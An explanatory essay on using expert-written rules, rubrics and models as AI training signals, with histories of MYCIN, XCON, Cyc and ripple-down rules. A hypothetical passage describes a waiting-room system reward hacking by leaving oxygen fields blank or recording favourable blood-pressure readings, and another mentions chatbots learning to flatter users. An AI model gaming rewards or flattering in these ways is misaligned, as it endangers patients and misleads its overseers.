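# Can code and models that experts write stand in for expert judgment as a training signal?

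## What does it mean to train an AI on what experts write instead of how they judge?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system learns from a training signal, which is information about which of its outputs are better than others. In medicine, law, finance and other skilled work, much of this signal has to come from experts, who can give it in two ways. They can make direct judgments, which are decisions about particular cases, such as whether a patient is urgent, whether a contract clause is too weak, or which of two answers is better. Or they can write artifacts, which a computer or a person with less training then applies without them. An artifact can be a rule, a formula, a small model, a program, a test or a list of marking criteria.

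Expert-written code and models are attractive as a training signal because the expert writes them once and they can be reused. It is uncertain how much of the expert's knowledge they contain, and what a system misses when it learns only from them and not from the expert directly.

Take a physician who wants to teach a system to sort people arriving at an emergency department. Some need a doctor at once and the rest can wait. The physician could read 1,000 old records and label each one, which at a minute a record takes about 17 hours. A million records would take more than eight years of full-time work. But the physician could also spend an afternoon writing ten lines (these are invented, and no hospital should use them):

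```
1   if patient does not respond:                urgent
2   if oxygen saturation < 92%:                 urgent
3   if systolic blood pressure < 90:            urgent
4   if heart rate > 130:                        urgent
5   if breaths per minute > 25:                 urgent
6   if chest pain and age > 40:                 urgent
7   if fever and on chemotherapy:               urgent
8   if sudden weakness on one side:             urgent
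9   if pregnant and bleeding:                   urgent
10  otherwise:                                  can wait
```

A computer can apply these lines to a million records in minutes, but some of the labels will be wrong. For example, a physician would immediately call for help if a 38-year-old man came in pale and sweating, with crushing chest pain. But line 6 does not apply to men under 40 and no line mentions pallor, so the rule labels him "can wait". If one record in 200 is like his, the million labels include 5,000 mistakes of the same kind. These errors are systematic, so a learner can pick them up as if they were part of the rule. A tired physician labeling by hand may make even more mistakes, but to the extent that they are random, they give a learner less of a pattern to copy.

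### Kinds of artifact and their uses

Artifacts fall roughly into four kinds, which have different histories and tend to fail in different ways. The boundaries between them are loose. For example, the ten lines above become a program as soon as someone types them into a computer.

| Kind of artifact | Examples from the emergency department |
|---|---|
| Rules and heuristics | The ten-line triage rule |
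| Small models | A score that adds up points for age, pulse and blood pressure; a spreadsheet that forecasts how many beds the night will need |
| Programs | A test that checks the answers of a dosage calculator; a reward function that turns waiting times and outcomes into one number; a simulator of the whole department |
| Rubrics | A weighted list of what a good handover note contains, with points for naming allergies and a penalty for inventing a drug |

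Any of these can produce labels for a system to imitate. The triage rule marks a million stored records, and the system learns to reproduce the marks. An artifact can also produce rewards for a system to maximize. The system acts first, the artifact scores what it did, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Labels cover cases that were fixed before training starts, and the system learns whatever mistakes the artifact makes on them. When the artifact produces rewards instead, the system's own behavior determines which cases the artifact has to score, including cases its writer never imagined.

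Four training methods come up again and again in this subject.

*Supervised learning* gives a system inputs with the desired answers and adjusts the system's internal numbers until its own answers come close to them. The desired answers can be the physician's 1,000 labels or the rule's million labels, and the procedure is the same whether a label came from a person or from line 6.

In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries something without an answer to copy, receives a number as its reward, and becomes more likely to do whatever scored well. Somebody has to decide which behavior scores well, traditionally by writing a reward function by hand.

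Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets the reward from people's choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic method in three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and train a second model, the "reward model", on them, then optimize the language model against the reward model's ratings.

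*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) uses a program to check each output, for example by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution. A verifier is a program or AI model that applies a test or a set of criteria during training. RLVR is simplest where outputs are either correct or incorrect, which is why it began with mathematics and code.

According to Lambert, RLHF emerged to handle problems that are hard to specify because people often cannot express what they prefer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly describes it as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned models of preference. So the method that made chatbots usable moved away from written artifacts and toward direct judgment. The move was partial, because the language model learns from a model of the judge, a formula fitted to past decisions, and a person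 does not judge each new answer.

Since then the movement has partly reversed. According to *Feeding the machine*, an article that The Verge published in December 2025, AI companies found ratings of chatbot answers to be a crude signal. Models learned superficial tricks from them, such as telling users that they had made an excellent point. Training on specialists' ratings often produced answers that sounded more expert but were still unreliable. Meanwhile RLVR was bringing large gains in mathematics and programming, and the companies wanted similar gains in work that no program can check. So they had professionals write out the criteria for a good answer. In rubric-based training, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains, an AI judge assesses an answer on each written criterion, and the results are combined into a single reward. This extends reinforcement learning to open-ended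 tasks, but the training depends strongly on the quality of the judge.

### Three places where something can go missing

A physician may know that a pale, sweating patient is in trouble but not write it down. The physician may have forgotten to, the records may have no field for it, or the physician may recognize the look without being able to define it. These problems need different remedies, but each leaves the same gap in what the AI learns.

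*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how large this loss might be. The study had an AI model write answers to 30 realistic legal tasks at three deliberately different levels of quality. Practicing attorneys then scored answers against rubrics written by legal experts and, separately, picked the better of two answers. The average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for the direct comparisons and 0.150 for the rubric scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Rubric scoring also took more than twice as long. No system was trained on either signal in this comparison, so training cannot explain the gap. But some of the gap probably reflects the fact that people find it easier to compare two things than to put a number on one, with or without a rubric, rather than what the written rubrics leave out. The researchers also set the intended order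 themselves, by varying the instructions they gave the AI model.

A system can learn the wrong lesson even from a perfect rule. Suppose nurses at one hospital measure oxygen saturation only in patients they are already worried about. A system trained on that hospital's records may learn that having a reading at all signals urgency, regardless of its value. It will then agree with the triage rule almost every time at that hospital, but not at one that measures everybody. But a system sometimes performs better than the rule or other artifact it learned from.

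Suppose a system runs the waiting room and is trained with a reward for every patient whom the ten-line program classes as able to wait. The system can raise its reward by treating patients well. It can also do so by leaving the oxygen field blank, if the program does not count a blank as below 92%, or by measuring blood pressure several times and recording the best result. The last two are examples of what machine learning researchers call reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

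In the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that in monetary policy, a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its usual wording, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

Selecting outputs by their score on an artifact can make the score overstate their quality, even when nothing looks like cheating. Suppose that an artifact's scores and an expert's judgments both follow bell curves over ordinary outputs and correlate at *r* = 0.8, which would be good agreement. If an output scores *a* standard deviations above average on the artifact, its expected quality as judged by the expert is *r* × *a* standard deviations above average. If 1,000 outputs are generated and only the top scorer is kept, it will on average be about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean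 by the artifact's measure and 0.8 × 3.24 = 2.59 by the expert's. The difference of 0.65 is error that was selected along with the quality.

On these assumptions, the winner is still far better than a typical output, so optimizing against an imperfect artifact can be well worthwhile. But the correlation of 0.8 describes ordinary outputs. Hard optimization leads to strange ones, like a waiting room full of blank oxygen fields, on which the artifact and the expert may not agree at all. Checking an artifact on a sample of past cases is therefore a weaker test than using it in training.

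### Why the choice matters for alignment

Expert time is scarce and expensive, so experts can't judge every output that matters. That is much of the reason to accept the losses above. Yang and colleagues valued the attorneys' time in their experiment at about $48,500 for roughly 3,000 assessments, or some $16 each. A model can produce far more answers than that during training, and still more in use.

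Difficulty is a separate problem from volume. As AI systems take on longer and more specialized work, fewer people can tell whether a result is right, and each check takes longer. At some point even experts may not be able to judge the output directly, though they might still be able to write a test for it. For example, a programmer who can't follow a clever sorting algorithm can easily write a program that checks whether the list came out sorted. It is less clear whether much professional work can be tested this way.

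Artifacts also have the advantage that people can read them. A second physician who reads the triage rule may well object to line 6 within a minute, while finding the same blind spot in 1,000 labels would take a statistical analysis. Yang and colleagues describe a similar tradeoff between rubrics and comparisons. Rubrics take a lot of work in advance, because experts have to name the dimensions of quality before they see the answers, but they leave a documented basis for each score. Comparisons may keep more of the knowledge that experts use without having put it into words. But they are harder to break down or audit afterwards, which is a real drawback for anyone who wants to know what a system has learned to value.

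### What laboratories now buy

Writing training material for AI has become an industry for professionals. There are no good statistics on its size, but *Feeding the machine* cites rough estimates from investors and insiders that AI laboratories spent more than $10 billion on training data in 2025, with most of the money coming from about five companies. Mercor, a San Francisco firm that recruits experts for this work, has grown especially fast. In August, The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reported that Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. Riley's *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (2026) reported that the firm raised money in November at a valuation of $20 billion, double that of a year before. Its main customers so far have been the leading AI laboratories. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs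 Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

Rubrics make up a large part of what these people write. Workers told The Verge that refining a single one can easily take 10 hours or more. At $400 an hour, ten hours costs $4,000, about the price of 250 assessments in the legal experiment. The finished rubric can then be used to score answers for only the cost of running a computer. In one example from a medical benchmark published by OpenAI, the question concerns an unresponsive neighbor, and an answer earns points for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR. That question has 16 other criteria, and the whole benchmark has nearly 50,000. People in the data industry say that AI labs order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for one training run. They have a reason to exaggerate because they are the sellers, but the spending estimates also suggest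 a very large scale.

Not everyone in the field expects the lists to be enough. Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer of the AI company Cohere, told The Verge that reinforcement learning is suited to a single reward function and works poorly when several conflicting values have to coexist. Vendors say demand is strongest in fields where work is both valuable and easy to verify, led by software engineering, followed by finance and consulting. Law is also popular, but its work has so far been harder to verify.

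Laboratories also buy programs, especially simulated workplaces where a system can practice. Mercor acquired Deeptune, whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for this purpose. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's announcement of its new funding, Foody (2026) argues that professional work depends on knowing both how a task is done and how a particular company does it, and that AI models inherently have neither kind of knowledge. Mercor sells expertise, so it has a commercial reason to take that view, but the view does fit with its shift toward building benchmarks around a single customer's standards.

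Experts are also paid to build small models. *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, Bloomberg, 2025) described an OpenAI project code-named Mercury that employed more than 100 former investment bankers as contractors. They earned $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models in Excel for transactions such as restructurings and initial public offerings. Each contractor was to submit one model a week and correct it after a reviewer commented, before it went into OpenAI's systems. The instructions also covered margin widths and the use of italics for percentages.

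A banker's finished spreadsheet can serve as an example for an AI to imitate, or as an answer key for checking the numbers in the AI's own attempt. In either role, it conveys formatting conventions better than the banker's reasoning. The conventions are easy to state and check, but the reasons for assuming 4% growth instead of 6% are in the file only if the banker wrote them there.

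## What did expert systems keep and lose when experts' rules were written down?

Researchers ran into the problem of the banker's missing reasons in the 1970s, when they began building expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's written rules to particular cases. The builders interviewed specialists, read the literature and typed in rules, rather than training the program in the modern sense. This makes expert systems a useful test, because any skill they showed must have come from what people had written down.

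The best-studied example is MYCIN, a system that researchers at Stanford University developed to advise physicians. It suggested drugs for bacterial infections of the blood and later for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. It often had to do so before a laboratory had identified the organism responsible.

### One rule at work

MYCIN's knowledge consisted of several hundred if-then rules. One of them, Rule 543, covers patients on corticosteroids, which weaken the immune system. Slightly shortened, it runs:

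```
if    the infection is meningitis
and   only circumstantial evidence is available
and   the infection is bacterial
and   the patient is receiving corticosteroids
then  the organism may be E. coli (0.4) or Klebsiella pneumoniae (0.2)
```

"Circumstantial evidence" here means facts about the patient, such as age or medication, as opposed to an organism the laboratory has found. The numbers in brackets are certainty factors, which run from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The people who wrote the rules chose the numbers by judgment.

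A separate part of the program, the interpreter, works out which rules to try. It uses backward chaining, which starts from the question to answer and works back to the facts that would answer it. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of the paper "The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System", traces a consultation about a patient named J. Smith:

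1. The question is which organisms may be causing Smith's meningitis. Rule 543 could help, and its first three conditions already hold. That leaves the corticosteroids.
2. Rule 395 bears on corticosteroids. If a patient is not immunosuppressed, it is certain (1.0) that the patient has not received them. So the interpreter now needs to know whether Smith is immunosuppressed.
3. Rule 343 bears on that. If a patient is not a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defenses against infection, it is certain that the patient is not immunosuppressed.
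4. The program asks the physician whether Smith is a compromised host.

The physician answers no. The program uses Rule 343 to infer that Smith is not immunosuppressed and Rule 395 to infer that Smith has not received corticosteroids. Rule 543 does not apply because its last condition is false. If the physician types WHY before answering, the program displays the rule it is testing.

If Smith had been taking corticosteroids, Rule 543 would have given *E. coli* a certainty factor of 0.4. Another rule gives the same organism 0.2 when an adult with bacterial meningitis is an alcoholic. MYCIN combines two supporting factors *a* and *b* as *a* + *b*(1 − *a*), so each new piece of supporting evidence closes part of the remaining gap to certainty. If both rules fully apply to a patient, the combined factor is 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52.

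### How MYCIN compared with specialists

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) provides the best evidence that rules like these can match specialists on a narrow task. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases of meningitis from the records of a county hospital. The researchers collected ten prescriptions for each case. One was MYCIN's and one was the treatment the patient had received. The other eight came from five Stanford faculty specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student, who all worked from the same written summaries as MYCIN.

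Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on treating meningitis, rated the 100 prescriptions. They marked each one as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. They did not know who had written each prescription, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "equivalent" or "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases in which most evaluators accepted the prescription, out of 10 |
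|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 |
| Five faculty specialists, average | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 |

MYCIN came first with 52 ratings, and the best of the faculty specialists had 50. Ten cases are too few to show that MYCIN was better than the specialists, but they do support the claim that it was about as good. The differences among the ten prescribers as a group were statistically significant, probably largely because of the student and the resident.

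The evaluators often disagreed with each other, so nobody could have satisfied them all, which helps explain why the winning score was only 65%. In one case, MYCIN and four of the eight evaluators chose penicillin alone. The other four preferred penicillin with a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice as not acceptable.

MYCIN always covered the organism that turned out to be responsible, and it did not get its score by recommending drugs against everything. The treating physicians always covered the organism too, but in eight of the ten cases they had prescribed two or three drugs, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

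Yu and colleagues attributed much of the program's success to thoroughness. Its rules covered more about meningitis than most physicians know, including subtle clues such as a headache that had lasted a week before admission, which suggested tuberculosis. The program never left out a rare disease once someone had entered it, and its rules were more up to date than any textbook. These advantages of written knowledge don't depend on the rules capturing everything a specialist knows.

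The design did favor MYCIN in one respect, because the Stanford specialists could not see the patients. They worked from a page of text about each one, written by someone who had already decided which findings to record. The comparison therefore couldn't measure what the specialists would have noticed by examining the patients themselves.

### What the rules left out

Clancey built a program called GUIDON to try teaching medical students with MYCIN's rules. The attempt showed that the rules contained the specialists' conclusions, but not the reasons for them or how the specialists approached a diagnosis.

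The rule against prescribing tetracycline to patients under 8 years old was one of the simplest, but it caused the most trouble. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls writing an essay in 1975 about why it was so difficult to understand. The rule leaves out every step of its justification. Tetracycline binds to growing bone and permanently darkens the child's teeth, people consider this undesirable, and so physicians avoid the drug.

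MYCIN could prescribe well without the reasons behind its rules, but a physician who knows those reasons also knows when to break a rule. The rule against giving children tetracycline prevents dark teeth, but if a child has a potentially fatal infection that tetracycline would cure, saving the child's life matters more. A student who has learned only the rule can't see this, and neither can an AI system that learns from a million prescriptions that follow the rule.

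Wallis and Shortliffe give another example. MYCIN had a rule for combining two antibiotics, carbenicillin and an aminoglycoside, but the rule didn't mention that they reinforce each other against serious *Pseudomonas* infections. Experts knew this, but such mechanisms were left out of the rules largely for efficiency. In other cases, the experts had no clear reason to record. When Clancey and colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively.

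The certainty factors had also lost information. In MYCIN's causal rules, a factor such as 0.4 usually combined how likely an organism was with how important it was to consider when choosing treatment, even though it looks like a probability. A rule's author might give a rare but deadly organism a high number because missing it would be a disaster. Nobody can separate the two judgments without asking the author, so anyone who reused the rules for a different purpose, such as estimating how common each organism is, would get wrong answers.

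Even the order of the conditions carried meaning. The rule about alcoholism requires that the patient be over 17 before it mentions alcohol. The age condition keeps the program from asking whether a small child drinks; it is not evidence about bacteria. Similarly, the rules check for meningitis first, then bacterial meningitis, then particular bacteria. Working from the general to the specific is sensible, but this plan exists only as a habit in how the authors ordered the conditions, and the rules never state that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

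Below that level, the program had no plan and tried rules in the order in which people had entered them. In one consultation it asked about neurosurgery, crowded housing, alcohol, ear infections and burns, one after another. A student who copied that sequence would learn nothing about how physicians narrow down a diagnosis.

Clancey calls these rules "compiled" knowledge, by analogy with software. A compiler turns source code, which has comments and a visible structure, into something that runs fast but is hard for a person to follow. The analogy is imperfect because most experts stopped needing to think about the steps after they had stayed the same from one patient to the next for a long time, rather than deliberately working through the steps and then deleting them.

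There are reasons to leave explanations out of the rules. Any explanation can be taken further, and a full account of the tetracycline rule would soon get into chemical bonding. Reasoning from first principles is also slow, so doing it for every patient would be inefficient. Experienced physicians mostly go straight from findings to likely causes, and return to the underlying mechanism when something doesn't fit.

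But some cases don't fit the rules. In the 1970s, a form of meningitis caused by the fungus *Coccidioides* appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area. People normally had to visit the San Joaquin Valley to catch it, but these patients hadn't been there. Unusual winds had carried the fungus to them. A physician who understands how the disease spreads can make sense of such a case, while rules that link the disease to travel cannot help. MYCIN could do so well in the evaluation with so much left out of its rules because the cases, though hard, were hard in ways its developers had anticipated.

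Clancey then helped rebuild the rules as a new system, NEOMYCIN, which stored the medical facts separately from the strategy for using them. For example, one strategic rule tells the program to pursue any unusual causes of a disease, and the medical facts list those causes. NEOMYCIN could then ask the broad question of whether a patient was a compromised host before asking about blood counts, as a physician would. So at least some of the missing knowledge could be written down, though recovering it took many hours of consultation with the rules' original authors.

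### Getting rules in and keeping them current

Those hours were typical of the field. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, used the term "knowledge engineering" for reducing a large body of knowledge to precise facts and rules. People usually also credit him with the idea of a "knowledge acquisition bottleneck". Its best-known statement is in a 1983 textbook by Frederick Hayes-Roth, Donald Waterman and Douglas Lenat: "Knowledge acquisition is a bottleneck in the construction of expert systems" (quoted in Gaines and Shaw, *Eliciting Knowledge and Transferring it Effectively to a Knowledge-Based System*).

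The textbook's explanation is mostly about communication. The knowledge engineer, who interviews the expert and writes the rules, knows far less about the subject than the expert does. The words that experts use with novices are often inadequate for solving problems, so the expert and engineer have to work out a better vocabulary together. By the 1990s many researchers had gone further. *Requirements Acquisition* (Shaw and Gaines, 1996) argues that "transfer" is a misleading word, because much of what ends up in the rules did not exist in the expert's mind beforehand. The expert and engineer build a model of the skill, which may work well without resembling how the expert thinks.

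Rules also go out of date. The best example comes from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which sold computers in so many combinations of parts that checking an order was skilled work. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes a program that took a customer's order, worked out what had to change for the system to function, and drew diagrams of how the components fitted together. DEC later called it XCON. By 1986, XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving the company an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*.

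XCON had about 750 rules when it arrived at DEC in 1980. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that after seven years it had 6,200, about half of which changed every year. That is about 12 rules every working day. Much of this reflected changes in DEC's products rather than mistakes by the experts. Wright (1993) cites DEC's own estimate that 40–50% of the knowledge about its products changed each year. For example, one rule that helps decide whether a disk fits in a cabinet has a condition that excludes five computer models by name (University of Auckland, rough English translation), so whenever DEC launched a new model, somebody had to consider whether it belonged on the list.

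Changing the rules was risky, too. New rules invariably affected a system's existing performance, according to *A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method*, even though people could in principle add them one at a time. DEC eventually developed a new rule language, RIME, to make maintenance easier, and began rewriting XCON in it.

The missing reasons make rules even harder to maintain. A newcomer has to know why a rule exists to change it safely, and MYCIN's developers had not recorded that. But labels that experts gave to old cases also go out of date, and nobody can fix a million labels by editing one line, as they might with a rule.

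On his page *Knowledge Acquisition*, Tom Gruber gives the bottleneck as the main reason expert systems never became widespread. Businesses chose databases instead because tables of facts are much easier to build and maintain. Gruber researched the bottleneck, so he may give it too much weight, but XCON's history supports his view, since the system needed constant expert labor even while it was saving millions.

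### Cyc and common sense

MYCIN had a rule that if a patient is male, he is not pregnant. No physician would think of this as medical expertise, but the program could not use the fact unless someone wrote it down. Every expert system needed some knowledge of this kind, and its builders added only as much as their subject required.

In 1984 Lenat, who co-wrote the 1983 textbook, began a project called Cyc to write down common sense once and for all. Lenat's earlier programs had made discoveries by following rules of thumb, but they stalled when they had exhausted the rules they started with. Lenat concluded that they lacked broad everyday knowledge. The plan was for people to enter millions of facts and rules by hand until the system had enough knowledge to learn by itself, by reading texts and running experiments.

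According to an essay on neonvagabond.xyz, Cyc grew to about 30 million assertions, cost $200 million and took 2,000 person-years of work. That is about $7 an assertion, which is cheap compared with today's expert-written rubrics. But Cyc never reached the point where it was supposed to start learning on its own. Language models later learned much of the same everyday knowledge from text that people had written for other reasons.

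This shows that Cyc's 30 million statements were not enough, but not that common sense is impossible to write down, since nobody knows how many more Cyc would have needed. The idea of writing it down still has supporters. *A Community driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) calls for a new body of curated knowledge that humans can examine and verify.

### Correcting one case at a time

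Some researchers concluded that the field had been asking experts for the wrong thing. Paul Compton and colleagues in Sydney spent years maintaining GARVAN-ES1, an expert system that interpreted thyroid tests. Compton and Jansen (1990), in *Diabetes expert systems*, argue from this experience that experts never report how they reach a decision. Instead, they justify the decision as correct, and their justification depends on the situation in which someone asks for it. It is accurate and sufficient in that situation, but problems arise when an engineer turns it into a general rule.

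Their alternative, ripple-down rules, keeps the context. The system goes into use with almost no rules, and the expert doesn't state general ones in advance. When the system gets a case wrong, the expert gives the right answer and picks out what distinguishes that case from an earlier one.

Suppose the emergency department physician builds a triage system this way. (The rules are again invented.) The system starts with only a default, that everyone can wait.

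1. A 62-year-old woman comes in with chest pain, and the system's answer is "can wait". The physician changes it to "urgent" and selects "chest pain" as the reason. The system stores the new rule together with her case.
2. A 19-year-old man has chest pain after a rugby tackle. The new rule makes him urgent, but the physician thinks he can wait. The system lists the ways in which he differs from the 62-year-old woman: his age, his sex, a recent blow to the chest, and pain that gets worse when someone presses on it. The physician selects the last two, and they become an exception to the chest pain rule.
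3. A 45-year-old driver has hit her chest on a steering wheel. It hurts when someone presses on it, so the exception classes her as able to wait. But she is pale and sweating. The system now lists how she differs from the rugby player, and the physician selects "pale and sweating", which becomes an exception to the exception.

```
everyone: can wait
    except if chest pain: urgent
        except if recent blow and worse when pressed: can wait
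            except if pale and sweating: urgent
```

A new patient starts at the top and moves down as far as the conditions hold. Each exception affects only patients who have reached the rule above it. The last line doesn't make every sweating patient urgent, so a sweating jogger with a sprained ankle can still wait. The expert can add that line without thinking about the rest of the system. Having to do so was the difficulty with XCON.

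The system now classifies the 38-year-old man whom the earlier ten-line rule missed as urgent. This is partly luck. If the physician had selected "over 40" as well as "chest pain" in the first step, the system would have made the same mistake, and someone would have had to notice and add another rule.

The method has long worked in practice. PEIRS, a system that added comments to laboratory reports at a Sydney hospital, went into use in the early 1990s with about 200 rules and grew to about 2,000. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* reports that a trainee pathologist built the rules. Kang, Preston and Compton explain in *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules* that the hospital needed a programmer only to set up the data at the start. PEIRS shut down after about four years because a new hospital computer system couldn't connect to it.

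*Ripple Down Rules*, a set of slides from the University of New South Wales, gives totals from a later study of a large private pathology practice. Pathologists added 16,558 rules while the systems interpreted 6,302,456 cases. They spent 353 hours on the rules, or 77 seconds each. Reading all the reports at a minute each would have taken about 105,000 hours. The slides put the error rate at 0.2%, with 1.3% in brackets and a question mark beside the word "error", so the accuracy is less certain than the time figures.

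The 77 seconds also exclude the time spent finding mistakes and spotting the feature that matters. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* points out that pathologists have already spotted that feature by the time they decide to add a rule, so they only have to select it. The same paper says that more than 800 such systems are in use and that over 80% of their patient reports go out without a human check. The paper draws on material from the company that sells the software, in which Compton has a small shareholding.

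How much the experts' explanations add to their answers is harder to determine. Kang and colleagues tested this with simulated experts, programs that selected the distinguishing features in place of a person. On a chess problem, the systems that these programs corrected made fewer errors at first than a machine-learning method that saw only cases and answers. The machine-learning method caught up after about 40% of the data and did slightly better overall when there were many cases. Simulated experts that selected features at random did worse than the others, so it matters which features the expert picks. But the simulated experts had learned from the whole dataset, including the test cases, so the early lead may be overstated.

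An IBM project to clean up Indian street addresses compared ripple-down rules with learning methods. They did about equally well on addresses from the region that had supplied the training data, but the ripple-down rules did much better on addresses from all over India. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* suggests that the rules reflected an understanding of what an address should be, while the other methods had learned the statistics of one region. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it.

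Ripple-down rules address much of the criticism of expert systems, but they still need an expert to judge cases directly and add a rule after each error. The rules can also only use features that are in the data, so the third step would have failed without a field for pallor. UNSW warns that with an unsuitable set of concepts, the system takes much longer to build and needs many more rules.

Above all, somebody has to notice the system's mistakes. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* aims to make such systems recognize when a case is beyond them and ask for help. In a pathology laboratory, a person who reads the reports can catch the mistakes. If the system's answers go straight into training another AI, nobody reads them or writes exceptions to correct the rules.

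## Can experts say how they reach their decisions?

The pathologists who add ripple-down rules only have to say what distinguishes one case from another, but someone who writes a triage rule, a reward function or a rubric has to say what matters in general, and usually how much. If Compton and Jansen are right that experts justify their decisions instead of reporting how they made them, this weakens nearly everything experts write for an AI to learn from. Psychologists have tested similar claims by comparing what people say influenced them with what actually did.

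### Ways of asking

Elicitation means getting experts to state what they know in a form others can use. Purdue University's teaching module *Knowledge Acquisition* describes several kinds of elicitation interview. *Facilitating the Development of Knowledge Based Systems* (Nwana, Paton and colleagues, 1991) reviews more specialized techniques.

| Method | What the expert does | What it mainly draws out |
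|---|---|---|
| Open interview | Describes the work and talks through examples | Vocabulary and typical cases |
| Structured interview | Lists the factors and the possible conclusions, then connects them | Rules |
| Twenty questions | Asks the interviewer for facts about an undisclosed case and explains each question | Which facts matter, and when |
| Card sorting | Sorts cards into piles several times and names the basis for each sort | Categories |
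| Repertory grid | Compares cases, then rates them on scales taken from the comparisons | Distinctions between cases |
| Thinking aloud | Says whatever comes to mind while solving a problem | The steps of a procedure |
| Critical decision method | Goes back over one difficult incident from memory, several times | What the expert noticed and considered at each turning point |

Cognitive task analysis refers to methods that combine interviews and observation to try to identify the decisions experts make during a task, as well as their visible actions. Analysts often interview several experts and merge their accounts.

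The repertory grid comes from the therapist George Kelly, who used it in the 1950s to learn how people make distinctions. Suppose an interviewer shows the emergency physician three patients' records and asks how two of them are alike and the third is different. The physician says that two of the patients were a bad color. That answer becomes a scale from "bad color" to "normal color", on which the physician rates every patient in the set. A dozen comparisons produce a table of patients and scales, and a program can look for scales whose ratings correlate and turn them into rules.

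The grid has therefore revealed pallor, which the ten-line rule left out, but not what the physician would do about it. According to Nwana and colleagues, an early program that automated the technique could elicit only simple classifications. It had trouble with causes, procedures and strategy, and many of the associations it produced were spurious. Thinking aloud is better for procedures, so the same physician might write quite different rules depending on who did the interview and how.

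A more basic problem, according to the Purdue module, is that the deeper experts' knowledge is, the less able they are to describe their logic, and when they try, they tend to rationalize.

### The reasons people give

Nisbett and Wilson made the classic case against trusting people's explanations in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They argued that people usually explain a judgment by working out what would plausibly lead someone to it, rather than by remembering how they made it.

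Nisbett and his colleague Bellows tested this by asking women to read the file of someone applying to be a counselor at a crisis center. The experimenters varied five things: whether the file made clear that the applicant was attractive, whether it gave her superb academic credentials, whether it mentioned that she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether it mentioned a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The women rated how likable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, and then said how each of the five things had affected each rating.

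Because the files varied, the experimenters could calculate the actual effects. For example, the effect of the coffee spill on liking was the average rating from women who had read about it minus the average from women who had not. Another group guessed how such facts would affect them without seeing a file.

| Rating | Correlation between readers' reports and actual effects | Correlation between readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
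|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were accurate about intelligence, but so were the outsiders, whose guesses correlated at 0.98 with the actual effects. Most people know that good credentials make someone seem intelligent. On the other ratings, the readers' reports had little or no relation to the actual effects, and the outsiders made the same mistakes. This suggests that both groups relied on the same common beliefs about what affects people.

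The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Each correlation compares group averages on just five factors, and critics who reanalyzed the data concluded that the readers had some access to their own reasoning. Nisbett and Wilson also say they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong.

The same caution applies to their most famous example, in which 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it mattered. Philosophers still dispute what this result shows, and *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the usual skeptical readings are wrong about what the shoppers should have been introspecting about.

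None of these people were experts. Nisbett and Wilson expected experts, such as car mechanics and university admissions officers, to do better where they had been explicitly taught what to look for. But they thought such experts were remembering the rules they had learned, not observing their own thinking. If so, a laboratory that pays a specialist for rules may get rules that are already in textbooks.

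They also predicted what people would overlook, including the order in which they saw things, the surrounding context, events that did not happen, and other people's posture and tone of voice. A physician may well use several of these to assess a patient.

### When verbal reports are reliable

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that most of the studies behind this argument asked people for information they never had, or asked too late. On their theory, people can report what they are paying attention to, because it is in short-term memory. If they simply say it aloud as they work, the report is usually reliable and barely changes how they do the task. Reports become unreliable when people must explain their motives, summarize many trials or fill in steps they have forgotten, because they then have to infer the answer.

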